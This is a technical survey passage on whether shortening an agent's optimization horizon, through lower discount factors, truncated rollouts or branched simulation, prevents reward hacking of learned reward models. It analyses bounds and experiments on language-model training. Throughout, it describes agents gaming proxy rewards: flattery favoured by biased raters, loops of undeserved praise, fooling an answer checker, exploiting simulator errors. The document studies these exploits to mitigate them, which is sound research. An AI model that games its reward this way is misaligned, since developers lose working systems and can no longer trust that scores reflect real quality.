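In a task where an honest action truly earns 0.60 per step and a shortcut earns 0.50, a reward model that scores both at 0.55 is wrong by 0.05 each time. If the tie breaks in favour of the shortcut, the agent loses 0.10 per step, or 10 in total when H_eval = 100. This loss equals the full-horizon bound, so the bound can't be tightened in general. Setting γ = 0 reduces the term 2εH from 10 to 0.1, but the agent still takes the shortcut and loses 10 because the error is in each step's immediate reward.

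In the other example, discussed earlier, any γ between about 0.78 and 0.84 kept the honest work and removed an exploit that earned 30 points. If the exploit is worthless to the designers, its reward is wrong by the full 30 points, so ε equals Rmax and the inequality guarantees nothing at any horizon, even though shortening the horizon helps.

The bound misses this because ε is only the largest error on any step. It does not measure when an error yields reward, or whether an agent needs several steps to reach it. In most documented reward hacking, an action scores highly but has little or no value, so ε is close to Rmax. Fixing one such error would leave ε unchanged if another equally large one remained. Zhu and colleagues prove a related point about dynamics: an arbitrarily small error can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal actions, while an error as large as the measure allows can leave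 every policy's value exactly right. A bound that depends only on ε therefore cannot replace measuring the timing and size of an exploit's rewards.

### Why more data may not fix the reward

Two assumptions of the 2015 theorems prevent them from applying directly to a reward model's mistakes, even if we treat those mistakes as another form of sampling error.

Theorem 1 assumes that the reward is fixed and that the agent knows it. This makes γ = 0 safe in the theorem, because with correct rewards and no lookahead there is only one policy to choose, and it takes the action with the highest immediate reward in every state. Jiang and colleagues point out that if the reward could vary along with the dynamics, every policy could be optimal at every γ. Lowering γ would then not reduce the number of policies to choose from. This problem applies to a myopic agent whose reward model favours flattery.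 The agent follows one policy, which is to flatter, but the argument from counting policies gives no reason to trust it.

The 2015 paper's other assumption is that estimates are wrong because they rest on too few observations, so the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If each observation of a reward has noise of 0.1, averaging 25 observations reduces the typical error to 0.02, and averaging 2,500 reduces it to 0.002. But if the people comparing answers consistently overrate flattery by 0.1, the estimate will be less uncertain after 2,500 comparisons and still 0.1 too high.

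*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) separates these components with a simple formula for a learned reward:

reward = α · true quality + (1−α) · spurious feature

With α = 0.8, a good answer with quality 0.9 and none of the spurious feature scores 0.72, while an answer with quality 0.7 and the full feature scores 0.76, so training favours the worse one. The paper attributes the imperfection to limited preference data, but the number of comparisons doesn't appear in the formula, and if raters do respond to the feature, unlimited data would produce the same ranking. The paper also constructs an example in which training lowers the rate of truly acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive beforehand. It treats each answer as one choice, so γ has no role in the problem or a solution.

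Short horizons may still help when an error is lasting. Jiang and colleagues credit Marek Petrik and Bruno Scherrer with the first proof, in 2008, that a lower discount factor can reduce losses from approximation errors, which arise when an algorithm simplifies a problem and which more data alone won't remove. But these are planning errors, which can occur even when the reward is correct.

Theorem 3 of the 2015 paper does allow the agent to estimate its rewards. It keeps the shortsightedness term and replaces the count of policies with a measure called Rademacher complexity, written 𝓡 here:

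planning loss ≤ Rmax · (H_eval − H) + 2H · ( 2𝓡 + 3 · Rmax · H · √( ln(4|S||A|/p) / 2n ) )

To compute 𝓡, one attaches a random plus or minus sign to each observation and measures how closely the best-suited policy's predicted returns can follow the signs. A large value means the available policies are varied enough to fit noise. Jiang and colleagues didn't prove that 𝓡 always rises with γ, but in 10,000 random problems it clearly rose with γ, and it fell with more data.

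Theorem 3 extends the argument for short horizons from uncertain dynamics to uncertain rewards, but not to biased ones. Its estimated reward is an average of noisy observations of the true reward, so it converges on the true reward. A developer's reward model learns instead from raters' choices, and its data never include the true reward of an answer.

### When a short horizon costs little

The bounds so far assume the worst-case loss from a short horizon. Shortening the horizon from 100 to 10 always adds 90 to the bound, as if all the value in a task lay beyond the tenth step, which is not true of many tasks. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) examines which features of a task might make this loss smaller. It assumes accurate models, to isolate the loss from any possible benefit of a short horizon.

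Two of these features appear in a bound that Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, restate and build on. Value-function variation, κ, is the difference in value between the best and worst states for an agent that follows the policy optimal under γ. It is small when no situation is much better or worse than another, for instance because the agent can recover from mistakes quickly. Action variation measures how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state. It runs from 0 to 2, and half of it, written a here, runs from 0 to 1. The loss from planning with γ is then at most

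a · κ · (γ_B − γ) / ((1−γ_B) · (1 − γ_B(1−a)))

The reference point γ_B is the Blackwell discount factor, the value above which raising γ no longer changes the best policy.

With γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1, the largest possible κ is 10. If actions also have full influence (a = 1), the formula gives 90, the same as before. If κ is 2, it gives 18. Keeping κ at 2 and reducing the influence of actions to a = 0.1 lowers the result only to 16.5, so influence has to be very small before it makes much difference. At a = 0 the loss is zero, and an agent can ignore the future completely. Lefebvre and Durand mention recommender systems as a possible example, if current recommendations don't affect how later ones turn out.

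For language models, the influence of an action depends heavily on the unit of optimisation. Within a single answer, every token leads to a different text, so a = 1 and only a small κ can keep the loss from shortsightedness low. Across conversations with unrelated users, an answer to one person doesn't change what the next person asks, so a is close to 0 and ignoring rewards from other conversations causes no loss.

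The same feature also determines whether a multi-step exploit can exist, because such an exploit needs early actions that change later states. Where a is 0, shortening the horizon loses no value, but there is no multi-step exploit to remove. Shortening the horizon helps most when κ is small for the true reward, because most honest work earns reward soon, and large for the proxy, because a distant state yields a big undeserved score. A low γ then gives up little real value while keeping the distant score out of training. Neither value of κ is easy to measure for a language-model agent, but a developer can often tell whether honest progress earns reward within a few steps.

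#### Agents that see only part of the situation

Most agents see less than the full state. A coding agent has read some files and not others, and a chat assistant doesn't know what the user will do with an answer. Lefebvre and Durand argue that this can reduce how much an agent loses by planning over a short horizon. An agent that can't tell states apart can't steer between them as precisely, so it gains less by planning far ahead.

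In experiments on 10,000 random problems with 10 states, the Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as states were merged into fewer distinguishable observations. When the agent could distinguish nothing, γ = 0 was already optimal. In another experiment, agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, had to balance a pole on a moving cart with noise added to the sensor readings. Without noise, the highest discount factor tested, 0.98, worked best. With moderate noise, some lower values did better. With heavy noise, the agents failed at every γ.

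The reward in these experiments was always correct, one point for each step before the run ended, so the results offer no evidence about exploitation. They support only the modest claim that a developer whose agent sees little of the system it works in may lose less than expected by lowering γ. Such an agent can still find an exploit in the part of the system it sees.

### Learning the reward with a shorter horizon

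Inverse reinforcement learning is closer to the problem of a learned reward. The algorithm observes an expert's actions and infers a reward function that would make them optimal. Xu and colleagues asked what happens when both the inference and the later planning use a lower discount factor than the expert's.

Their main theorem has the same form as the 2015 bound, with one term for the loss from shortsightedness and another for the loss from estimation error. The second term grows with H² and falls with the number N of demonstrated actions. Because the dynamics are known, a reward error of at most ε causes a loss of at most 2εH, but the limit on ε also grows with the horizon, which gives the second factor of H. A reward inferred at a high γ has to explain the expert's actions through their distant consequences, which leaves more room for wrong explanations when there are few demonstrations.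 But if a developer already has a finished reward model, changing γ does not affect the errors in its scores.

The theorem also relies on a restriction on the reward functions. Xu and colleagues count the policies that could be optimal as the reward function varies, and show that at γ = 0 there is only one. That can be true only if, in each state, the same action has the highest immediate reward under every reward function considered. If an honest correction had the highest immediate reward under one function and flattery had the highest under another, there would be two myopic policies. The restriction therefore excludes the errors that produce single-step exploits and allows only errors about later consequences. Within those limits, the theorem supports the approach proposed in *MONA*, in which a shorter horizon addresses multi-step errors and other methods must address the rest.

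Xu and colleagues tested two established inference algorithms on four grid-based tasks with a true discount factor of 0.99. They counted the states where the learned policy chose a different action from the expert. In every task and at every amount of data, some discount factor below 0.99 produced fewer mistakes than 0.99. The best discount factor was high with very few demonstrations, because looking ahead helped the agent extend what it had learned to nearby states the expert hadn't visited. It fell sharply as more demonstrations arrived, then gradually rose again as overfitting became less of a problem. Scarce data therefore doesn't always call for a short horizon, even when sampling error is the only error.

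Xu and colleagues chose γ by cross-validation, training on 80% of the demonstrations and testing on the other 20%. This did almost as well as choosing γ with full knowledge of the expert's policy. It works because the held-out actions come from an expert who is optimal under the true reward. A developer could do the same with human comparisons, holding some out to test policies trained at different values of γ. But if the raters share a preference for flattery, the held-out comparisons contain it too, and the procedure would select the horizon that best satisfies it. Testing for exploitation therefore requires a judge whose errors differ from the reward model's.

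## Lowering the discount factor

Lowering γ is the simplest way to shorten the optimization horizon because it only requires changing one number. The planning-loss bound limits how much an agent can lose from this change, but it doesn't describe how learning changes. Later work addresses this by proving that a lower γ is equivalent to more familiar changes: a penalty on large value estimates, noise in the environment's dynamics, and pessimism about where actions lead. These changes protect against errors in values or dynamics, but they don't correct a wrong reward.

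### What a lower γ is equivalent to

Many algorithms learn the value of each state by temporal-difference (TD) learning. After every step, the algorithm adds the reward it received to γ times its estimate for the next state, and moves its estimate for the previous state towards that sum. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, compared two versions of this procedure. One uses a reduced γ. The other keeps the task's own discount factor, γ_eval, and adds a penalty for each state s with estimated value V(s):

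penalty = (γ_eval − γ) / (2γ) · V(s)²

Lowering the discount factor from γ_eval to γ produces the same value estimates at every update as keeping γ_eval and adding a penalty on the estimates, provided the penalized version multiplies rewards by γ_eval/γ and the learning rate by γ/γ_eval. The penalty pulls estimates towards zero, which helps when a few lucky observations have made a state look better than it is. On 1,000 random 4×4 grid problems, a lower γ made value estimates more accurate when data were scarce. A standard penalty on the size of the learned parameters worked about as well.

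Lowering the discount factor acts as a penalty on large value estimates, which protects against errors in those estimates. It does little about errors in the reward, because the penalty depends only on the size of the estimate. A state that leads to an exploit gets the same penalty as one that leads to equally rewarded honest work. The immediate reward for a flattering answer also still counts in full.

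The second equivalence applies to planners that estimate the dynamics and then compute the best policy under that estimate. Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proved that planning with γ gives the same policy as planning with γ_eval in a noisier model, where on each step the agent has probability 1 − γ/γ_eval of jumping to a uniformly random state. The jump has the same expected value from every state, so it adds the same constant to the value of every action and doesn't change which is best. The ordinary dynamics keep a weight of γ/γ_eval, which lowers the effective discount factor from γ_eval to γ.

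The equivalence with random jumps also shows why a lower γ weakens multi-step exploits. With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the chance of a random jump is about 9% per step, so a five-step plan finishes without one 62% of the time and a twenty-step plan 15% of the time. A legitimate plan of the same length is just as likely to be interrupted. The rewards are the same with and without the jumps, so the equivalence gives no protection against a reward that is wrong to begin with.

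*The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) identified a drawback of lowering γ, which *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) develops further. The random jumps have the same effect as adding imaginary observations to the data in proportion to the real ones. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 adds one imaginary observation for every ten real ones. An action observed 20 times gets 2, and an action observed 2,000 times gets 200, even though they are least needed there. The 2021 paper had tested whether uneven data caused harm and found no clear pattern. In the 2024 simulations, adding a fixed number of imaginary observations to every action worked better than lowering γ. A developer with a learned reward has a similar problem, because a single γ shortens the horizon just as much where the reward model is reliable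 as where it is not.

The table shows what several values of γ amount to when γ_eval is 0.99.

| γ | Penalty on the squared value estimate | Chance of a random jump per step | Imaginary observations per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 4% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 9% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 49% | 98 |

*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that learn from recorded data and can't try anything new. The agent plans for a set of possible worlds. Each follows the estimated dynamics most of the time, but with a small probability makes the agent jump to another state, regardless of what it did. A lower γ selects the policy that does best in the worst of these worlds, where the jump is the worst possible one instead of a random one.

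Such an agent is pessimistic about what happens after its actions but not about the reward, because every world in the set has the same reward function. It therefore doesn't prepare for the possibility that a high score is a mistake. Hu and colleagues found pessimism about what follows an action useful mainly when data were plentiful and the algorithm had no other safeguard against overconfidence. In algorithms that already had one, a lower γ helped when data were scarce or covered the good actions poorly.

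### The discount factor and the λ of advantage estimation

PPO has a second setting, λ, which is also between 0 and 1 and is easy to mistake for a discount factor. To estimate whether an action turned out better than expected, PPO uses the rewards that followed and value estimates from a separately trained network, called the critic. λ determines how much PPO relies on those rewards rather than on the critic's estimates for the states along the way.

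Rathnam and colleagues write out the resulting return, in which a reward k steps after the immediate one has weight (γλ)ᵏ instead of γᵏ. The critic's estimates make up for the missing weight. Removing them leaves ordinary discounting with a factor of γλ.

Suppose an exploit yields no reward for nine steps and 10 points on the tenth, and the critic has learned to predict this. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the first action still gets credit for all 10 points, with 6.3 coming from the observed reward and 3.7 from the critic's estimates. With γ = 0.95 and λ = 1, the first action gets credit for only 6.3. Lowering λ therefore doesn't remove the incentive for a multi-step exploit once the critic is accurate, though it may slow learning of the exploit while the critic still predicts no reward.

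Many developers now use GRPO, which generates several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. GRPO has no critic, so developers have no λ of this kind to set.

### One reward at the end of a response

Yang and colleagues report that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1. In the usual set-up, the model receives a single reward R after its last token. If the response has T tokens, the return at token t is

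γ^(T−t) · R

Discounting can't change the ranking of two responses of equal length, since it multiplies both rewards by the same number. If a 300-token answer with an exploit scores 0.9 and a 300-token answer without one scores 0.8, the answer with the exploit ranks higher at every γ above 0.

The order can change when responses differ in length. The table compares a response rewarded after 200 tokens with one rewarded after 600, both evaluated from the start.

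| γ | Short response, R = 0.8 | Long response, R = 1.0 | Short response, R = −1 | Long response, R = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.9999 | 0.78 | 0.94 | −0.98 | −0.94 |
| 0.999 | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.82 | −0.55 |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.002 | −0.13 | −0.002 |

When the rewards are positive, the short response has a higher discounted reward than the better-scoring long one once γ falls below about 0.9994. This corresponds to an optimization horizon of roughly 1,800 tokens, three times the length of the longer response. When the rewards are negative, delay shrinks the penalty, so the model gains by writing more.

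This is awkward for learned reward models, because their scores have no natural zero. The Bradley–Terry model fits only the differences between scores, so subtracting 2 from every score leaves all its predictions unchanged. With γ = 1, the subtraction doesn't change which response is best. With γ = 0.999, the subtraction turns the scores of 0.8 and 1.0 into discounted values of −0.98 and −0.55, so the short response, which had led by 0.11, now trails by 0.43.

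A developer who wants to discount such scores therefore has to choose a zero point first, which determines whether training favours short or long responses. Even if the scores are centred on zero, discounting favours shorter responses among those that score above average and longer ones among those that score below. A checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one avoids this problem because no reward is negative.

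### Experiments with γ below 1

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) used a checker of this kind to train four language models on mathematics. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each token of reasoning, but did not discount a separate reward for correct formatting. They aimed to save computing time by shortening the reasoning without losing accuracy.

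The theory behind this is that a γ close enough to 1 only breaks ties. If a model answers correctly with probability p and its correct responses average L tokens, its expected discounted reward is approximately

p · (1 − (1−γ)(L−1))

As γ approaches 1, accuracy dominates, and length matters only between equally accurate policies. But γ may need to be very close to 1. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time with 200 tokens, and another is right 89% of the time with 150. The more accurate policy has the higher discounted return only when γ is above about 0.9998, a horizon of about 4,500 tokens. The safe range depends on the problems and on the policies the model can learn, so Ayoub and colleagues recommend finding it by lowering γ until training accuracy starts to fall.

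The table gives their results on six sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy is the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt, and length is the average number of tokens.

| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Length, γ = 1 | Length, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1 | 91.1 | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9 | 81.1 | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8 | 64.6 | 491 | 385 |
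| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5 | 24.8 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, Minerva | 28.5 | 29.9 | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 59.5 | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Minerva | 27.2 | 27.4 | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Olympiad | 35.1 | 34.8 | 798 | 684 |

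Responses became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy mostly stayed the same. Accuracy was stable partly because the researchers reported, for each model, the value of γ that gave the shortest responses while still matching the undiscounted run's accuracy in training. In a separate sweep on a smaller model, lowering γ kept shortening responses but could reduce accuracy.

When Ayoub and colleagues discounted the whole response instead of just the reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes omitted the formatting tags that the checker needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers. Ayoub and colleagues also warn that a model can collapse, learning to stop early and losing its ability to reason. To prevent this, they penalised rapid drift from a recent copy of the model.

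A low γ also weakens the training signal for early tokens. At γ = 0.99, the first token of a 1,000-token response gets credit for only 0.004% of the final reward. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that if a problem needs more reasoning than the horizon covers, the model may not learn the value of the correct answer. The paper still favors discounting over a fixed penalty per token, which can teach a model to stop before solving the problem. Ayoub and colleagues point out that for checked answers, a small enough penalty per token has the same effect as a γ near 1. The danger therefore comes mainly from discounting or penalizing tokens too heavily.

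Developers don't have to use the same γ for every reward. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with separate discount factors for correctness and for a penalty on repeated text. A low γ worked best for the repetition penalty because it concentrated the penalty on the offending tokens. Correctness needed a higher γ. When it was too low, performance fell and the model quickly abandoned any approach that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer. This suggests that a developer could use a short horizon only for rewards with local causes and keep a long one for the rest.

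*Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (Chawla, Salvi and Baidya, 2026) tests a different kind of discounting. It leaves the reward unchanged and reduces the weight of each token's update according to how uncertain the model had been up to that point. One version does this for all responses, the other only for those with below-average rewards. On 500 GSM8K problems, a 3-billion-parameter model reached a final accuracy of 84.6% with standard GRPO, 84.8% with the first version and 84.6% with the second. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 66.0%, 65.0% and 68.6%, respectively. These differences are within the margins of error, about 3 points for the larger model and 4 for the smaller. The paper also reports steadier training on the larger model, but that comparison is hard to trust because the paper lists identical variance figures for both model sizes under two of the three methods.

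Pushing for shorter responses eventually lowers accuracy, whatever the method. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of controlling length on mathematics and programming tasks. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate length and then levelled off or declined. Beyond that peak, a model's most common answer still became more accurate with length, so the losses came from its answers varying more.

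#### Reward models that prefer long answers

None of these experiments tests whether discounting can correct a reward model that overrates long responses, which it might do because it favours short ones when rewards are positive. Ayoub and colleagues scored answers with a correctness check, and Chawla and colleagues used rewards based on written rules. Yang and colleagues describe the use of γ below 1 to control length as largely unexplored.

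Discounting seems poorly suited to correcting length bias. Suppose a reward model adds 0.0005 points for each extra token, regardless of quality. When γ is near 1, discounting a response's score R removes about (1−γ)·R per token, so γ = 0.9995 cancels the bias exactly when R is 1. When R is 4, it removes four times the bias, and when R is −1, it doubles the bias. Some newer reward models already rank short wrong answers above long correct ones, and discounting positive scores would make that error worse. A length correction that doesn't depend on R would at least act evenly across responses.

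### Rewards that people give step by step

The clearest evidence that a low γ can prevent exploitation of a learned reward comes from older work in which people trained agents by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) fitted a reward model to these key presses, then varied how far ahead the agent looked when maximising the predicted reward. Earlier such systems had usually discounted heavily, with γ at 0.7 or 0.75 in several cases and 0 in Knox and Stone's own method.

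People tend to praise more than they punish. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward, including several whose agents performed very badly. This creates a problem in tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal, because reaching the goal also ends the rewards. If the moves around a loop earn more praise than punishment, the agent can keep collecting reward by circling it indefinitely. At γ = 0.99, a loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step is worth about 50. Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem and had already described it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. The boat that kept collecting items instead of finishing its race exploited a programmed reward in the same way.

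One experiment used reward models from 19 people who had taught a simulated car to climb a hill by rocking back and forth. With a discount factor (γ) of 1, agents trained on all 19 models ended with the worst possible performance, as did 18 of the 19 with γ = 0.99. Performance was best at low γ. As γ rose, the agents collected more predicted reward per episode but did worse at the task, which is the divergence between proxy and true reward that marks overoptimization.

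The trainers in that experiment had taught agents with γ = 0, so their feedback might have suited a short-sighted learner. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in which people taught an agent to cross a small grid while it learned with one of five discount factors. Success again fell as γ rose from 0 to 1. Of the 42 resulting reward models, 35 contained at least one loop with positive total reward. Trainers adapted to some extent, giving relatively less praise to more far-sighted agents. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work.

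These results support shortening the horizon, but they depend on rewards that arrive at every step. A language model that gets one score at the end of its response can't accumulate reward by repeating the same actions. An agent that earns rewards at each step until it finishes could have an incentive to repeat actions instead of finishing.

Knox and Stone also found a remedy that keeps the long horizon. Whenever the agent reached the goal, they returned it to the start and let rewards continue, so finishing no longer meant losing future rewards. Success rates were then similarly high at all four values of γ below 1. The far-sighted agents had also learned more about the purpose of the task. When they blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 agents successfully trained with γ = 0.99 found another way to the goal. Only 1 of 14 did at γ = 0.9, and none did at lower values. An agent trained with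 γ = 0 learns which moves its trainer likes, so its trainer has to specify the behaviour in much more detail.

The remedy relied on an agent that could recalculate the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per step, which isn't possible in larger tasks. When Knox and Stone switched to an algorithm that mostly updated the squares near the agent, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250, even though rewards still came after the goal. They suspect that praise made familiar squares look better than unexplored ones, which kept the agent close to where it had already been.

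## Cutting rollouts short

A rollout is a run of the policy in the real environment or a simulator. A large enough reward late in a rollout can outweigh a discount, but truncation excludes every reward after a fixed number of steps, whatever its size. However, many methods with short rollouts add an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. If that estimate comes from the same flawed reward, the policy can still benefit from exploits after the cutoff.

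### Hard truncation and bootstrapping

Hard truncation credits an action with the rewards of the next H steps and nothing else:

Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γ^(H−1) · R(t+H)

Bootstrapping adds one more term, γ^H · V, where V is the critic's value estimate for the state where the rollout stops.

In an earlier example, routine work earned 1 point per step, a legitimate project earned 12 points at time 5, and an exploit earned 50 points at time 10. No value of γ kept the project and removed the exploit, but hard truncation at H = 6 does both. The table shows the value of each plan at time 0, with γ = 1 and an episode that ends after time 10. The agent returns to routine work after finishing the project.

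| Plan | Rewards at times 0–5 (hard truncation) | Accurate critic's estimate for times 6–10 | Total with bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Project | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| Exploit | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Hard truncation gives the project a higher return than the exploit, while bootstrapping does the reverse. The critic learns from the same proxy reward, so it assigns a high value to any state from which the agent goes on to complete the exploit. If the critic is accurate, the bootstrapped total equals the full return at every H. Rollout length then affects how noisy training is and how much compute it takes, but not which plan has the highest return, so only hard truncation shortens the optimization horizon.

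The exploit may not return until later in training. Suppose that from time 6 the agent completes it with probability q and otherwise does routine work. An accurate critic then values the state at time 6 at 50q + 5(1−q), which exceeds the project's total of 17 once q is above 0.27. Training also increases q, because a six-step rollout from time 6 includes the reward at time 10. A check early in training could therefore miss an exploit that appears later.

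Hard truncation has a similar gap, because the window moves forward with the agent. With H = 10, the exploit's reward lies outside the window only at time 0, so an agent that takes the first step by chance then has an incentive to take the rest. With H = 6, the agent has no incentive to take any of the first five steps. If it takes each such step by chance 5% of the time, the exploit's reward enters the window in 5% of episodes at H = 10 and in about 3 out of 10 million at H = 6. The shortest window that still covers the legitimate work is therefore the safest.

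Hard truncation also requires rewards during the task. If an agent makes 200 tool calls and gets one reward at the end, a 10-call window gives the first 190 calls a return of zero, whatever the agent does. A developer could have a judge score the work at each cut, but a judge trained to predict the final proxy reward functions as a critic. The camera gridworld, where limiting the planning steps prevented the exploit, avoided this problem because its rewards arrived within that limit.

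### Truncated responses in language-model training

Developers can't tell from the word "truncated" in a language-model method's name which kind of truncation it uses. ByteDance's *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) generates up to 8,000 tokens of a response, updates the model, and continues the unfinished response in the next round, up to a limit of 24,000 tokens. It doesn't discount future rewards (γ = 1) and gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. An unfinished response has no reward yet, so the training signal for its tokens comes only from changes in the critic's estimates. The critic learns from the final rewards of completed responses. If a model could fool the answer checker at token 20,000, the critic could pass credit for that back to the first 8,000 tokens.

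The method uses short windows to speed up training, so that processors don't sit idle while the longest responses finish. It cut training time by 60% compared with the previous best method and reached 62% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The evaluation covers accuracy, response length and efficiency, but not whether the model exploits the checker.

A cap on the length of the whole response is closer to hard truncation, because a response that reaches the cap before giving its answer can't earn the reward for a correct one. *DLER* (2025) uses such a cap as a length penalty and describes it as simple enough to alleviate reward hacking. More elaborate length penalties give a model more to exploit, but a cap doesn't fix flaws in how the answer is scored. An exploit that fits under the cap still earns its full reward, and with γ = 1 every token in the response gets credit for it.

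Caps also make training less stable. *DLER* found that truncation increased the variance of the estimates of how much better one response was than another, and that this variance biased them. To fix this, it scales the estimates by the spread of rewards across the whole training batch, whereas GRPO uses only the spread among responses to a single prompt.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways to handle responses cut off by a length cap. The first excludes them from the training signal, in case they are misleading. The second marks them as worse than average, which worked better. It shortened responses and didn't stop the model from improving later under a longer limit. Under a short limit, much of the early gain came from learning to finish in time, and accuracy on finished responses began to improve only after about 100 training steps. Reward under a cap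 can therefore rise mainly because responses get shorter.

### Branched rollouts in model-based policy optimization

Most of the research on rollout length concerns agents that learn a simulator of their environment and practise inside it. Errors in the simulated dynamics compound over a long run. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, addressed this with model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which replaces a few long simulated runs with many short ones that branch off from real experience. The algorithm repeats four steps:

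1. It trains a group of seven neural networks on real experience to predict the next state and reward.
2. The agent acts in the real environment and stores what happens.
3. After each real action, the algorithm picks 400 stored states at random. From each one, it runs the current policy for k steps inside the learned simulator.
4. It updates the policy 20 to 40 times on the simulated data, using a standard algorithm called soft actor-critic.

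When rollouts start from stored states, their length doesn't have to match the length of the task. The tasks in the experiments lasted 1,000 steps, but a one-step rollout could start anywhere in them.

Janner and colleagues prove a limit on how far the real return can fall below the return in branched rollouts. With H = 1/(1−γ), it simplifies to

real return ≥ branched return − 2 · Rmax · (γᵏ · H² · ε_policy + k · H · ε_model)

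Both errors run from 0 to 1. ε_policy measures how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the stored states, and ε_model measures how far the simulator's predictions are from the real dynamics under the current policy. Longer rollouts reduce the ε_policy term, because the current policy has more time to reach the states it would normally visit, but they increase the ε_model term, because prediction errors accumulate.

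Adding one step to a rollout of length k reduces the first term by γᵏ · H · ε_policy and increases the second by H · ε_model, so the extra step improves the bound only if γᵏ · ε_policy is larger than ε_model. With γ = 0.99 and ε_policy = 0.1, the best length is 69 steps if ε_model is 0.05, 11 steps if it is 0.09, and zero if it is 0.1 or more.

The formula is too sensitive to use for choosing k, and its guarantee is very weak. At the best length of 11 steps, it allows a loss of nearly 2,000 when Rmax is 1 and no policy can lose more than 100. Another version of the bound doesn't require measuring the simulator's error under the current policy. It replaces ε_model with the more pessimistic ε_model + 2ε_policy, where ε_model now refers to the older policy's data. Each extra step then increases the loss the bound allows, so the best length is zero and the simulator appears useless. Janner and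 colleagues justify using a simulator with measurements showing that, with more training data, its prediction error grew more slowly as the policy changed.

Short rollouts worked well in the experiments. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule increased the rollout length k from 1 to 15 steps during training, but keeping k at 1 throughout retained much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, even though the simulator was still accurate enough to produce them, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO matched the performance of soft actor-critic alone after 300,000 real steps instead of 3 million.

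These results don't show that a short optimization horizon is enough. Soft actor-critic trains a critic to estimate total discounted future reward, so even one-step rollouts use bootstrapping. Shortening the rollouts limits how long the agent relies on the simulator, but the agent still optimizes for the distant future.

Janner and colleagues tested whether a trained Hopper policy exploited the simulator's mistakes by comparing its return in the simulator with its return in the real environment. A policy that exploited those mistakes would score much better in the simulator. The two returns were highly correlated, and across all the tasks the simulator tended to underestimate the real return. But the test used the real environment's reward as the standard, and the reward predictor learned from that same reward. If the environment had given too much reward for some behaviour, the simulator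 would have learned the same error, and the comparison would not have revealed it. Short branched rollouts would not have fixed that error either, because they address errors in the dynamics rather than the reward.

### Rollout lengths that adapt to the simulator's error

A simulator's accuracy usually varies from state to state. A robot's simulator may predict free movement well and collisions badly, so a single rollout length k is too long in some states and too short in others.

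*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) trains a separate function to estimate how much prediction error accumulates over the next h steps from each state. This function is trained like a critic, with prediction error in place of reward. The agent averages the value estimates from rollouts of different lengths, weighting each length in proportion to e^(−error/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weight falls as the error grows. If the estimated errors for 0, 1 and 2 steps are 0, 0.5 and 3, then at τ = 1 the weights are 60%, 37% and 3%.

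The researchers tested this in a grid of four rooms with a simulator that was perfect in three rooms and predicted random positions in the fourth. The adaptive agent stopped using the simulator in the faulty room and learned faster than an agent without one. An agent with a fixed rollout length failed to learn. The adaptive method was less successful when the simulator was still learning, because the simulator's errors kept changing. The method beat the alternatives only after the researchers trained the simulator on just the half of the data with the smallest estimated errors.

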